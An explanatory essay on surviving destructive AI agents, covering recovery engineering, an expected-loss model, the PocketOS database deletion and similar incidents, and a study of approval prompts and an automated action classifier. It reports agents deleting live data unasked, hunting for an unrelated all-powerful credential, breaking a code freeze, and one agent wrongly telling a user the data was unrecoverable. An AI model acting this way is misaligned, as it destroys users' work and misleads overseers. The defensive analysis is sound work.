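# Designing systems to survive destructive AI agents rather than prevent them

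## Preventing damage and surviving it

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act on other computer systems. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and by itself it only produces text. Tools turn some of that text into actions, such as running a command, changing a database record or sending an email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, defines agents similarly. In a typical run, a person states a goal and the model writes a command. A surrounding program executes the command and returns the output, and the model writes the next one. The loop continues until the model stops or somebody interrupts it.

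Most commands need permission, and an agent gets it as any other program does, by presenting a credential (a password, secret key or token that a service accepts as proof of identity). The service can check the credential but not whether the request is wise. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote together, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical company whose agent installs software patches and can write to files across the company's devices. When an insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, it does both because its permissions allow it to.

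Agents also work at machine speed. In TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, a September 2026 news story, a developer says Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,218 files from a live project in under two minutes. That is about 470 files a second, so a person who took half a minute to react would already have lost about 14,000. The exact figures deserve some caution because the story rests on one person's Reddit post, since deleted, but the rate is ordinary for a computer.

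### Two strategies

A *destructive action* deletes, corrupts or disables something its owner wanted to keep, whether through error, manipulation or intent. The obvious defence is *pre-action approval*, in which a person or program must approve an agent's action before it runs. Approval prevents the harm when it works, but it takes attention, and Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

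Designing for survival assumes that some destructive actions will get past preventive measures. Its three practices are limiting the blast radius, injecting faults and rehearsing recovery.

The *blast radius* is everything that one action, credential or failure can damage. For example, engineers shrink it by giving an agent a key that opens the test database but not the live one, or by keeping backups under a separate account.

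A *fault* is something going wrong in one part of a system, and a *failure* is the system no longer doing its job. A dead disk is a fault, but it causes no failure if another disk holds the same data and takes over. *Fault injection* means causing a fault on purpose to see whether the system keeps working. *Chaos engineering* is fault injection run as a controlled experiment, often on the live system, with a stated hypothesis and a rule for when to stop. Most injected faults imitate *random faults*, which happen without regard to the damage they do. An *adversarial fault* is one that somebody picks to do the most damage.

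A *recovery drill* is a practised restoration of data or service by the people and tools that would do it in an emergency. It measures the *recovery point*, which is how much recent data the restoration loses, and the *recovery time*, which is how long it takes. If the last backup ran at 2 a.m., an agent deletes the database at noon and the service returns at 3 p.m., the recovery point is ten hours and the recovery time is three hours. Strictly, *restoration* brings back the earlier state. Sometimes only *compensation* is possible, which makes up for a change without fully reversing it, as a refund does for a wrong charge.

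### Repair time and time between failures

The engineering case for survival is much older than AI agents. *Embracing Failure* (Brown and Patterson, 2001) argued that the builders of internet services relied on three false assumptions: that hardware and software can have negligible failure rates, that designers can predict how a system will fail, and that people make no mistakes during maintenance and repair. It cited older failure studies against the third assumption. System administrators' errors accounted for 42% of failures in a 1980s study of Tandem computers, which were sold as fault-tolerant. Human error accounted for 52% of American telephone outages between 1992 and 1994, excluding outages caused by overload.

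Failure rates that are negligible for one machine matter at scale. When Google ran about 8,000 machines, memory faults disabled roughly 1% of them a year, which came to more than one machine a week. Similarly, an agent that errs once in ten thousand actions will make ten errors, on average, in a hundred thousand.

Brown and Patterson's remedy, *recovery-oriented computing*, already included all three practices: partitioning systems to contain faults, building in fault injection, and running "fire-drill" exercises for operators on live systems. They wanted the exercises because recovery code is hard to test and so is often untested or buggy. They also kept prevention, to make recovery necessary less often. *Recovery Oriented Computing* (2002), by David Patterson and colleagues, added failure data from internet sites, where operator error was the leading cause of outages, and treated such errors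 as facts to cope with.

Fox (2002), in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, gave the quantitative version. Availability, the share of all hours in which a system works as it should, is

A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

MTTF is the mean time to failure, the average time a system runs before it fails. MTTR is the mean time to repair, the average time from a failure until the system works again. Availability depends only on the ratio of the two, since A = 1 / (1 + MTTR/MTTF). A system that runs 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair has an availability of 1,000/1,010, or 99.0%. Halving the repair time raises this to 1,000/1,005, or 99.5%, and doubling the time between failures has the same effect, since 2,000/2,010 equals 1,000/1,005.

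Fox's best reason for preferring to work on repair is that people can measure it. Disk makers at the time quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, and checking such a figure takes many machine-years of operation. Repairs took hours or days, so anyone could time one. The argument carries over well to agents. A team can time a restoration this week, but nobody knows how often next month's agent will delete the wrong thing on an unfamiliar task.

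Fox also compared outages of different lengths. In April 2002, eBay was down for 280 minutes. One six-minute outage a week would have given it about the same availability over a year, but each outage would have affected far fewer users.

*Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, a later summary of the project, also notes that 99.999% availability allows about five minutes of downtime a year, which is unachievable if people must take part in every operational decision. This is an argument against requiring human approval when an agent is repairing a broken service, but a weaker one when the agent is deleting old files, because the deletion can wait until somebody has looked.

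Availability is a seriously incomplete measure of the damage from destructive actions because it only tracks how long a system is up. A shop that comes back online in six minutes without last month's orders scores the same as one that comes back in six minutes with all its data.

### Expected loss from an agent

Expected loss, the average loss over many repetitions, takes the data into account:

expected loss = N·q·(1 − c)·[D·(1 − r) + K]

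An agent takes N actions, a share q of which are destructive, so it makes N·q destructive attempts. Approval catches a share c of these attempts, and the rest run. Each one that runs causes damage D, the value of what it can reach. Restoration recovers a share r of that value and costs K in labour and lost business. If nobody has arranged for recovery, r and K are both zero.

In an invented example, an agent takes 100,000 actions, one in 10,000 is destructive, D is $1 million and K is $20,000. With no protection, the ten destructive actions cause a loss of $10 million. Approval that catches half of them reduces the loss to $5 million. With recovery alone, all ten run, but if it restores 95% of the data, each costs $50,000 in lost data and $20,000 in restoration work, for a total of $0.7 million. With both approval and recovery, five run at $70,000 each, for a total of $0.35 million.

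Most of the gap between $5 million and $0.7 million comes from assuming 95% for recovery and 50% for approval. Approval alone matches recovery alone when c = r − K/D, which here means catching 93% of destructive actions. At equal percentages, approval is slightly better because a blocked deletion leaves nothing to clean up. The comparison therefore depends on the percentages an organisation can achieve, and only measurement can show how often human reviewers catch a bad action. The formula also leaves out the cost of running each defence. At 30 seconds each, 100,000 approvals would take more than 800 hours, while backups need storage and drills need staff.

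It is more useful to compare designs when the estimates are wrong. One design is *sturdier* than another, with respect to some assumption, if it loses less when that assumption is false. The table below recalculates the invented example for a reviewer who catches 10% of destructive actions instead of 50%, and for useless backups that waste the $20,000 of restoration work.

| What proves true | Approval alone | Recovery alone | Both |
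|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates hold | $5.0m | $0.7m | $0.35m |
| Approval catches only 10% | $9.0m | $0.7m | $0.63m |
| Backups restore nothing | $5.0m | $10.2m | $5.1m |
| Both estimates are wrong | $9.0m | $10.2m | $9.18m |

Recovery holds up better when an organisation has misjudged its reviewer, and approval when it has misjudged its backups. An organisation with both should worry more about its backups, because misjudging them costs millions, while misjudging the reviewer costs $280,000.

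In the bottom row, where both defences fail, limiting each action's blast radius to $100,000 worth of data would cut the loss from $9.18 million to $1.08 million. This limit works without an attentive reviewer or a good backup, which is a strong reason to start with it.

One cause can also defeat both layers at once. Multiplying (1 − c) by (1 − r) assumes that approval and recovery fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose the backups are in the same account as the database and nobody on the team realises it. The reviewer approves a deletion, believing that a copy exists elsewhere, and the deletion destroys the copy too. If one of the five actions that get past approval also destroys the backups, the loss with both layers in place rises from $0.35 million to $1.3 million. Averages are a poor guide to the damage from an attacker, who would look for exactly that kind of action.

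### Anticipation and resilience

The choice between preventing harm and recovering from it has a longer history outside computing. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called the two strategies *anticipation* and *resilience*. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he questioned whether adding more safety measures improves safety, and defined resilience as "learning from error how to bounce back in better shape". He thought resilience was usually the better strategy. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that shares his doubts about regulation, summarises the reasoning in *Risks in the Modern World*: many serious risks, perhaps most, come as surprises, so being able to survive a disaster is worth more than taking precautions against the ones people expect.

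The argument from surprise is good, and it applies to agents. A filter that blocks a list of dangerous commands fails against one nobody thought to list, while a backup works no matter what deleted the file. Resilience in Wildavsky's sense also includes learning and a general capacity to deal with any kind of trouble. Recovery drills come closer to this than nightly backups do, because the people who run them learn about their own systems.

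No one has to choose between preventing damage and surviving it. Lodge (2009), writing about how governments manage risk, says natural hazards call for decisions about both how much defence to build in advance and how to deal with the aftermath.

Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew a related distinction in economics in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). They used *self-protection* for measures that make a loss less likely, such as a burglar alarm, and *self-insurance* for measures that make it smaller, such as a farmer storing water against a drought. In the expected-loss formula, approval is self-protection because it lowers the number of destructive actions that run. Smaller blast radii and better backups are self-insurance because they reduce the loss from each one.

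### Losses nobody can recover from

Resilience cannot help with a loss that nobody can recover from, because recovery requires a survivor and something to rebuild from. Wildavsky considered prevention usually inferior to resilience, but he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large harms. For an unrecoverable loss, r is zero in the formula, and the only ways to reduce the loss are to let fewer destructive actions run or to put less within their reach.

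Ehrlich and Becker's theory covered goods that a market values properly. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, worked out how the economics change for irreplaceable things, such as family snapshots, good health or the life of a child. They wrote U_b(W) for the well-being of an owner with wealth W who keeps the thing, and U_a(W) for that of an owner who has lost it. The most the owner would pay to avoid the loss, which they called the ransom R(W), is given by U_a(W) = U_b(W − R(W)). The ransom for a replaceable good is just the price of another one, while the ransom for an irreplaceable good normally rises with wealth.

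If insurance is sold at a fair price, a rational owner buys cover until an extra dollar is worth the same whether or not the loss occurs. For a replaceable good, that leaves the owner equally well off either way. Money is less useful to someone who has lost an irreplaceable good, so the owner stops buying cover sooner and would still prefer to avoid the loss. Even a risk-averse owner will therefore usually buy less than full cover for an irreplaceable good.

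That result concerns compensation, which is money paid after a loss, whereas a backup returns the lost thing itself. Family snapshots were a fair example of irreplaceable property in 1977, but a family that keeps a second copy of the files can now replace them. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, from November 2026, reports that a Claude agent deleted a year of William Baude's constitutional law notes at the University of Chicago. Baude recovered them through Dropbox, a file-storage service. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse outcome, in which the agent had access to the production server and the finished season was lost along with months of work.

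Backups cannot undo a payment, a leaked secret or an email that a customer has already read. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls were irreversible. That is still about 8,000 calls, and the percentage doesn't measure how much harm each could do. A Claude model classified the calls from what it could see of each one, but whether a deletion is reversible often depends on a backup that the model could not see.

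The sensible response is to reserve approval for actions that nobody can undo. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible side effects before enabling a change to an agent, and applying stricter controls to them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve actions where an error would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. They also advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practice matures.

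*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) turns the sorting into a rule for agents that repair failing services. Each proposed repair gets a rollback-confidence score,

RC = 1 − (B / B_max)·(1 − r)

where B is the repair's estimated blast radius, B_max is the largest among the repairs proposed in the same incident, and r is now a score from 0 to 1 for how easily operators can undo that type of repair. A repair that scores at least 0.6 runs automatically, and any other goes to a person. Undoing a configuration change has an r of 0.90, so it always passes. Restarting a service has an r of 0.10 and passes only if its blast radius is below about 44% of the largest.

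The rule sends roughly the right repairs to human review, though the r values come from only 30 hand-labelled recoveries. A bigger weakness is that B_max is relative, so if every available repair is dangerous, one with 40% of the worst blast radius still runs without review.

Recovery can also cause damage. Candea, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Recovery-oriented computing*, conceded that recovery can fail and called for several lines of defence. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, describes a new way that agents can make it fail. After operators return an agent to an earlier saved state, it may write a slightly different version of a request it has already sent. The receiving service treats this as a new request, and a payment goes out twice. To prevent that, the system has to record irreversible effects and replay the record instead of sending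 the request again. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

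## An AI agent deletes a company's database: PocketOS, April 2026

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use to handle reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The database was on servers that PocketOS rented from Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder and Railway both published accounts of the incident.

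The deletion happened on Friday, April 24. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Jer Crane, wrote that it happened on a Friday afternoon and called April 23 the day before. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives April 24. Some reports say "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. The mistake probably comes from Crane's post, which he published that day.

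### Nine seconds

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's *staging environment*, a version of the software where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a service's data.

Deleting a volume requires a token. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could do anything else, but it gave access to everything in the account.

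The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway commands. The request contained the token, the name of an operation (volumeDelete) and the volume's ID. Railway's server handled the request as it would have handled one from any script, accepting the token and deleting the volume in nine seconds.

When Crane asked why a staging task had reached live data, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID. That reply is weak evidence about what went on inside the model, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour even if the explanation is false. But the explanation is consistent with how Railway organises storage. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance,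 which is the volume as it exists in one environment. A command to delete the whole volume could therefore affect environments other than staging.

The agent also had written instructions never to guess and never to run destructive commands on the code repository unless the user asked. Crane correctly concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". Instructions influence a model's behaviour, but the permissions on its token limit what it can do.

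The volume's backups were deleted with it. Railway had warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". About a year earlier, a customer, tlonny, wrote in the forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* about often wiping test volumes and worrying about accidentally wiping the live one and losing its backups too.

The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from calendars, emails and records from Stripe, a payment company. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them.

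### How the data came back

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post within ten minutes of the deletion. When Crane published his full account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Those 30 hours are how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote, though news stories often give them as the length of the outage. PocketOS was already running again by then, on the old data. The missing data came back on Sunday, roughly two days after the deletion. Crane and Cooper agree that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact, according to the ABC News story *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026).

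The technical work took about 1% of the recovery time. PocketOS spent the rest waiting for someone who knew that a copy existed and could restore it. Better backup software would not have shortened that wait, but a recovery drill might have, because people who practise a restoration have to find out which copies exist and whom to call.

The recovery seems to have been complete. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer was back "with all their data", and Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered it. Neither gave the age of the restored copy, so the exact recovery point is unknown and a few hours of Friday's bookings could be missing.

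According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps two kinds of backup. Customers can schedule their own, and Railway separately keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster. The API request had deleted Railway's records of the backups along with the volume, so the backups looked unavailable on screen. Cooper mentioned both kinds in his statement to ABC News but didn't specify which had held PocketOS's data.

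This is hard to reconcile with what Railway told other customers that month. On April 13, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the same API operation. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. A day later, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026), in *Volume accidentally overwritten*, asked for help with three months of overwritten data, and Railway's support bot replied that the company had no infrastructure-level snapshots beyond the backups customers set up themselves. Perhaps the disaster backups did not cover those two cases, or perhaps support staff did not know about them. Either way, customers could not have relied on the disaster backups in their planning.

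PocketOS survived by luck, because there was a copy that it had not arranged and did not know about. Public attention probably helped too, as its founder's complaint had drawn more than 6.8 million views by the following Wednesday.

### What Railway changed

Railway's main change was to delay deletions. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups and promised to make it clearer how much access each new token gives.

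Two weeks later, Railway introduced point-in-time recovery for Postgres, a widely used database program. Customers who turn it on can restore a database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks. Cooper said the improvements Railway was discussing with Crane were in development before the incident, so the incident may have had little to do with this feature.

After the changes, wiping a Railway volume still deletes all of its backups. Railway's customer guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, warns of this and advises customers to keep copies elsewhere.

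### Narrower credentials

A service can attach a list of permitted operations to each token and check every request against it. If Crane's token had allowed only changes to domains, Railway's server would have refused the deletion. Other hosts offer this kind of limit. Cloudflare (2026) introduced a permission that lets a token close users' sessions without letting it change an organisation's other settings. Akamai's *Delete a volume* documents that a token needs a permission specific to volumes before it can delete one. This limits which tokens can delete a volume, but Akamai warns that the deletion cannot be undone.

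Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have used a safer token. Crane complained that every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest access available. Each is partly right. Railway's *Public API* describes tokens for a whole account, for one workspace (a team's shared area), and for a single environment within a project. These differ in where they work, but the documentation gives no way to make one that can change domains and cannot delete volumes. The narrowest token that could manage PocketOS's live domains would probably have been able to delete its live volume too, so using it in April might well have made no difference.

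Separating the credentials for staging and production (the live system) would have helped more. Under this arrangement, each key works in only one environment, and production keys stay off any machine where a staging agent runs. PocketOS could have done most of this with Railway's single-environment tokens. An agent that found only a staging token should have been unable to touch production, although the shared volume ID makes it somewhat uncertain how Railway would have handled the request.

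Where tokens are stored matters as much as what they give access to. This agent searched for another credential when its first one failed, so a production token in a neighbouring folder would have defeated the separation. Tokens that expire quickly reduce this risk. Railway's newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens after a person logs in through a browser, and leaves no token on the disk.

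Narrow credentials both prevent damage and help a company survive it. They would have prevented the loss of the live database, but the agent could still have deleted the staging one. PocketOS would have lost some test data and perhaps an afternoon's work, which a small company can easily survive. Narrow credentials also help against human attackers. When credentials are shared, one break-in can cause losses across the whole company, as happened at the shipping company Maersk in 2017.

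### Backups under another account

A scheduled program can back up the database to storage under another account, ideally at a different company, where the main account's credentials don't work. This doesn't prevent a deletion, but nightly copies would have limited PocketOS's loss to at most a day's data, and Crane could have started restoring on Friday afternoon without waiting for Railway.

Backups need separate credentials as well as separate disks. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a service that stores backups in "vaults", independently of the volume, so they survive when someone deletes the volume. But an agent with a powerful enough token could delete the volume with one request and the backups with another. Google Cloud therefore also lets customers block the deletion of backups.

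Railway's guide includes a short program that copies a database every night, and recommends it to anyone who wants a copy that survives whatever happens to the project. But the guide's example stores the copy inside the same project, where an account-wide token like Crane's could presumably reach it. The guide also mentions storage outside Railway, which is better for this purpose.

Crane blamed Railway and Cursor for most of what happened, and his criticisms of both are largely fair. But PocketOS controlled this safeguard itself. A single practice restoration that spring would have revealed that its newest independent copy was months old. Many other companies have also failed to test their backups, including the code-hosting firm GitLab in 2017.

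### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, a service hides or freezes data first and destroys it later. Abdelwahab describes Railway's process in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. The software marks a volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators. If someone cancels, it removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise, it destroys the data when the time runs out. If the process breaks down, the software clears the mark and reports the error, so the data is kept.

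This would have changed the outcome with less effort than any other fix. Crane knew about the deletion within ten minutes and could have cancelled it from the email. The service would still have gone down, because a frozen volume cannot serve customers, but probably only for minutes. A delay only helps a system survive a destructive action, because the agent's request still succeeds and somebody then reverses it. Railway had already built the feature for its website but had left it out of the API, which programs use to send commands at machine speed.

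Forty-eight hours is a short window, since a deletion at 4 p.m. on a Friday becomes permanent at 4 p.m. on Sunday, possibly before anyone is back at work. Customers also have to know how to cancel the deletion. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026) describes a customer who tried to rescue a deleted volume within the 48 hours in July 2026 by attaching it to another service. The volume appeared to be attached, but nobody could read it. By the time Railway's bot explained that the right method was the link in the email, the customer had given up on the data. It was only development data, but ten minutes of practice would have prevented the loss.

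A bigger gap is that the delay only covers deleting a volume. In May, Railway told muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, that the 48 hours applied to a deleted volume but not to a wiped one. In September another customer, pernorrgren, in *Volume data loss*, found every important table in a database empty, although the volume was healthy. The customer had never turned on backups, and Railway's bot answered that the company could not recover data lost in that way. The delay therefore does not protect against an agent that empties a database from the inside. Point-in-time recovery covers that case, if the customer has turned it on beforehand.

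### Caps and confirmations

A service can cap deletions by counting how many each token has made in the past hour and refusing any beyond the limit. This would not have saved PocketOS, because the agent made only one request, which even a cap of one an hour would have allowed. Railway's existing limit of 10,000 API requests an hour for customers on its Pro plan protects against overload, and a single request was far below it. A useful cap would have to measure the amount of data deleted, for example by refusing to let any token delete more than a gigabyte an hour.

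Counting deletions works much better when an agent deletes things one at a time. In the Claude Code case that TechRadar reported, a cap of 100 deletions an hour would have saved all but 100 of the roughly 48,000 files. The cap has to be enforced where the deletions happen, which on a developer's own computer means in the operating system or the program that runs the agent's commands. Like narrow credentials, it both prevents most of the deletions and keeps the rest small enough to survive. But legitimate clean-up jobs also delete thousands of files, and people tend to switch off a limit that keeps interrupting them.

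Crane complained that Railway did not even ask him to type the word "DELETE" to confirm the deletion. Typing a word helps people because it interrupts a habit, but an agent intent on finishing its task would probably have supplied whatever the API asked for. Railway's command-line tool also has an option that skips the confirmation.

Crane's better suggestion was a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a code sent to a phone. Railway's website already had a somewhat similar check. Only administrators could make destructive changes there, and they had to enter a second login code if they had set one up. Requiring confirmation in the API would have delayed the deletion until somebody responded. This is pre-action approval, a purely preventive measure that works only if the person gives the right answer. Crane would surely have refused to delete his live database, but he might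 not have realized that he was being asked to do so if an agent he knew was working on staging had requested approval to delete volume 3d2c42fb.

Requiring a person to approve every deletion would also break the scripts that companies use to create and delete test systems all day, so it makes sense to reserve the step for live data. The step also has to cover requests sent straight to the API. Railway's command-line tool now refuses to delete files from a volume when an AI agent runs it, but the PocketOS agent used the API instead.

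### Replit, a television series and a law professor

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company that makes software-building tools. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, but the freeze was only an instruction and the agent still had the permissions to break it. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it, according to the technology writer Jack Vanlightly.

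In both the PocketOS and Replit incidents, the person affected heard, or reasonably believed, that the data was gone when a good copy still existed. An agent's statement about whether its own damage is reversible deserves very little trust, and a hosting company's first answer deserves only somewhat more. The reliable way to find out is to try restoring the data, preferably before an emergency.

The outcome was worse for the television series that lost its finished season. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 that the backup had also failed, so nothing could be recovered and the season had to be edited again weeks before its release. A company without a working backup can only redo the work, even if that means extra wages and missed broadcast dates.

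Tom's Hardware reported in November that William Baude, the law professor who recovered his files through Dropbox, had only asked his agent to renumber some pages. The agent deleted his syllabus along with the year of notes. Dropbox, an ordinary consumer product, also delays deletion by keeping deleted files for a limited time, and this protected Baude's work better than a television production's arrangements protected a season of its show.

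### A biased sample

We can't tell from these cases how often agents destroy data, because that would require counts of both destructive actions and all agent actions, and press reports supply neither. Press reports also over-represent certain incidents, because editors are more likely to run a story about a lost television season than one about a lost test database, and the victims have to be willing to talk in public. Companies have little reason to tell anyone about an incident if they restored everything in ten minutes, and may have good reasons to keep quiet if they lost everything.

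There are clearly more cases than the ones in the news. In *Poll*, Herb Sutter wrote that he regularly hears of agents unexpectedly deleting production data across companies and industries, and he asked readers whether they had seen agents do harm. Even a large response would not show how often it happens, because people who have seen it are more likely to answer.

The same bias affects any estimate of recovery. Three of the four cases compared here ended with the data restored, but that doesn't justify expecting a 75% chance of recovery. Crane's post reached millions of people, and Railway's chief executive stepped in. The customer who had sent Railway the same command eleven days earlier posted a short message on a support forum and got one reply, saying the data was gone.

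## Approval before each action: the Claude Code study

A confirmation request might have saved PocketOS's database, but only if the person who received it had read it properly. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people read such requests properly. The company was replacing the user with a second AI model as the default reviewer of risky actions in its coding agent, Claude Code, and the experiment was a large part of its argument for the change.

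### Permission prompts

Claude Code runs the model inside a program that checks each proposed action before carrying it out. In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, the agent can read the project's files freely, but before most actions that edit a file, run a command or use the network, the program displays the action and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026 that users could not start a large task this way and walk away.

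Many users avoid the prompts by writing a rule that approves certain commands in advance, or by starting the program with an option that skips nearly every check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands by June 2026, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Many of the rules approve any command that runs Python. That amounts to approving everything, since a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can. OpenAI found the same rule among a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, its coding agent.

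*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many approval requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving rather than from growing trust.

Approval prompts can fail even when the user is alert. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, 105 of which involved a problem with the user's review. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script does.

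### A classifier in place of the user

Auto mode uses a *classifier*, here a language model, to decide which proposed actions to allow and which to block. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules come first and allow actions that change nothing, such as searching files. Edits inside the project's folder also go ahead, on the reasoning that the developer can review them later through version control, which stores earlier versions of each file. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one allowing Python, that users wrote to avoid prompts.

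Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier, which works in two passes. The first gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons about whether the user authorised it. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second pass cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, the second pass also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

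The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. An agent therefore cannot argue for a bad command, and text planted in a web page never reaches the classifier. But this also removes useful context. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it invented.

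When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. This limits how long an agent can try variations on a forbidden command. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, if nobody is there to ask, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with its other work.

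Two of auto mode's default rules closely fit the PocketOS case. One blocks an agent from searching for other credentials after a login error. The other blocks it from deleting stored data that it did not create and the user did not name. But auto mode is a feature of Claude Code, and the PocketOS agent was running in Cursor.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

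The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In the expected-loss formula, these percentages are values of c, the share of destructive actions that approval catches. Both are below the 93% at which approval alone matched recovery alone in the invented example.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

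The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed, so both must have caught 137 and missed 110. Having one of these testers review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught only 5% of what the classifier missed, perhaps because the same commands were hard for both. A tired reviewer adds almost nothing to an automated one, though a person who saw only a few requests might do better.

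### Doubts about the comparison

Chance is not much of a worry with 1,053 people. The margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points either way.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it benefits when customers leave agents running for hours. Its article does not list the dangerous commands. If they came from the categories that the classifier has rules against, 89% overstates the classifier's performance. The article also doesn't explain how Anthropic chose when to make each swap. Unless the timing was random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest, and their 5% would partly reflect their own habits.

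The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. They were paid to finish a task in a disposable environment, so approving a command that would wipe it was perhaps sensible. Developers working on their own projects probably refuse more commands, but they would have to refuse more than six times as many as the testers did to match the classifier. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

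### Catch rates in other settings

People do much better when they expect trouble. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats, and the players knew to look for them. Over roughly 409,000 decisions, the average player caught two-thirds of the threats. Players caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands, about the same rate as Anthropic's classifier in its own test.

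The players' vigilance led to false alarms. They blocked a routine command for deleting old build files 45% of the time. They also often missed danger that wasn't visible in the command itself. The command "npm run analyze" runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and 65% approved it even though the agent's history, displayed just above, included code that sent data to an outside server.

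Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better approval prompt helps. They had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In a typical unsafe case, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it has filled with raw invoices. With a short description of the action, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the command reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced it to 33%. With a version that stated the consequence in plain words ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows"), they approved 24%.

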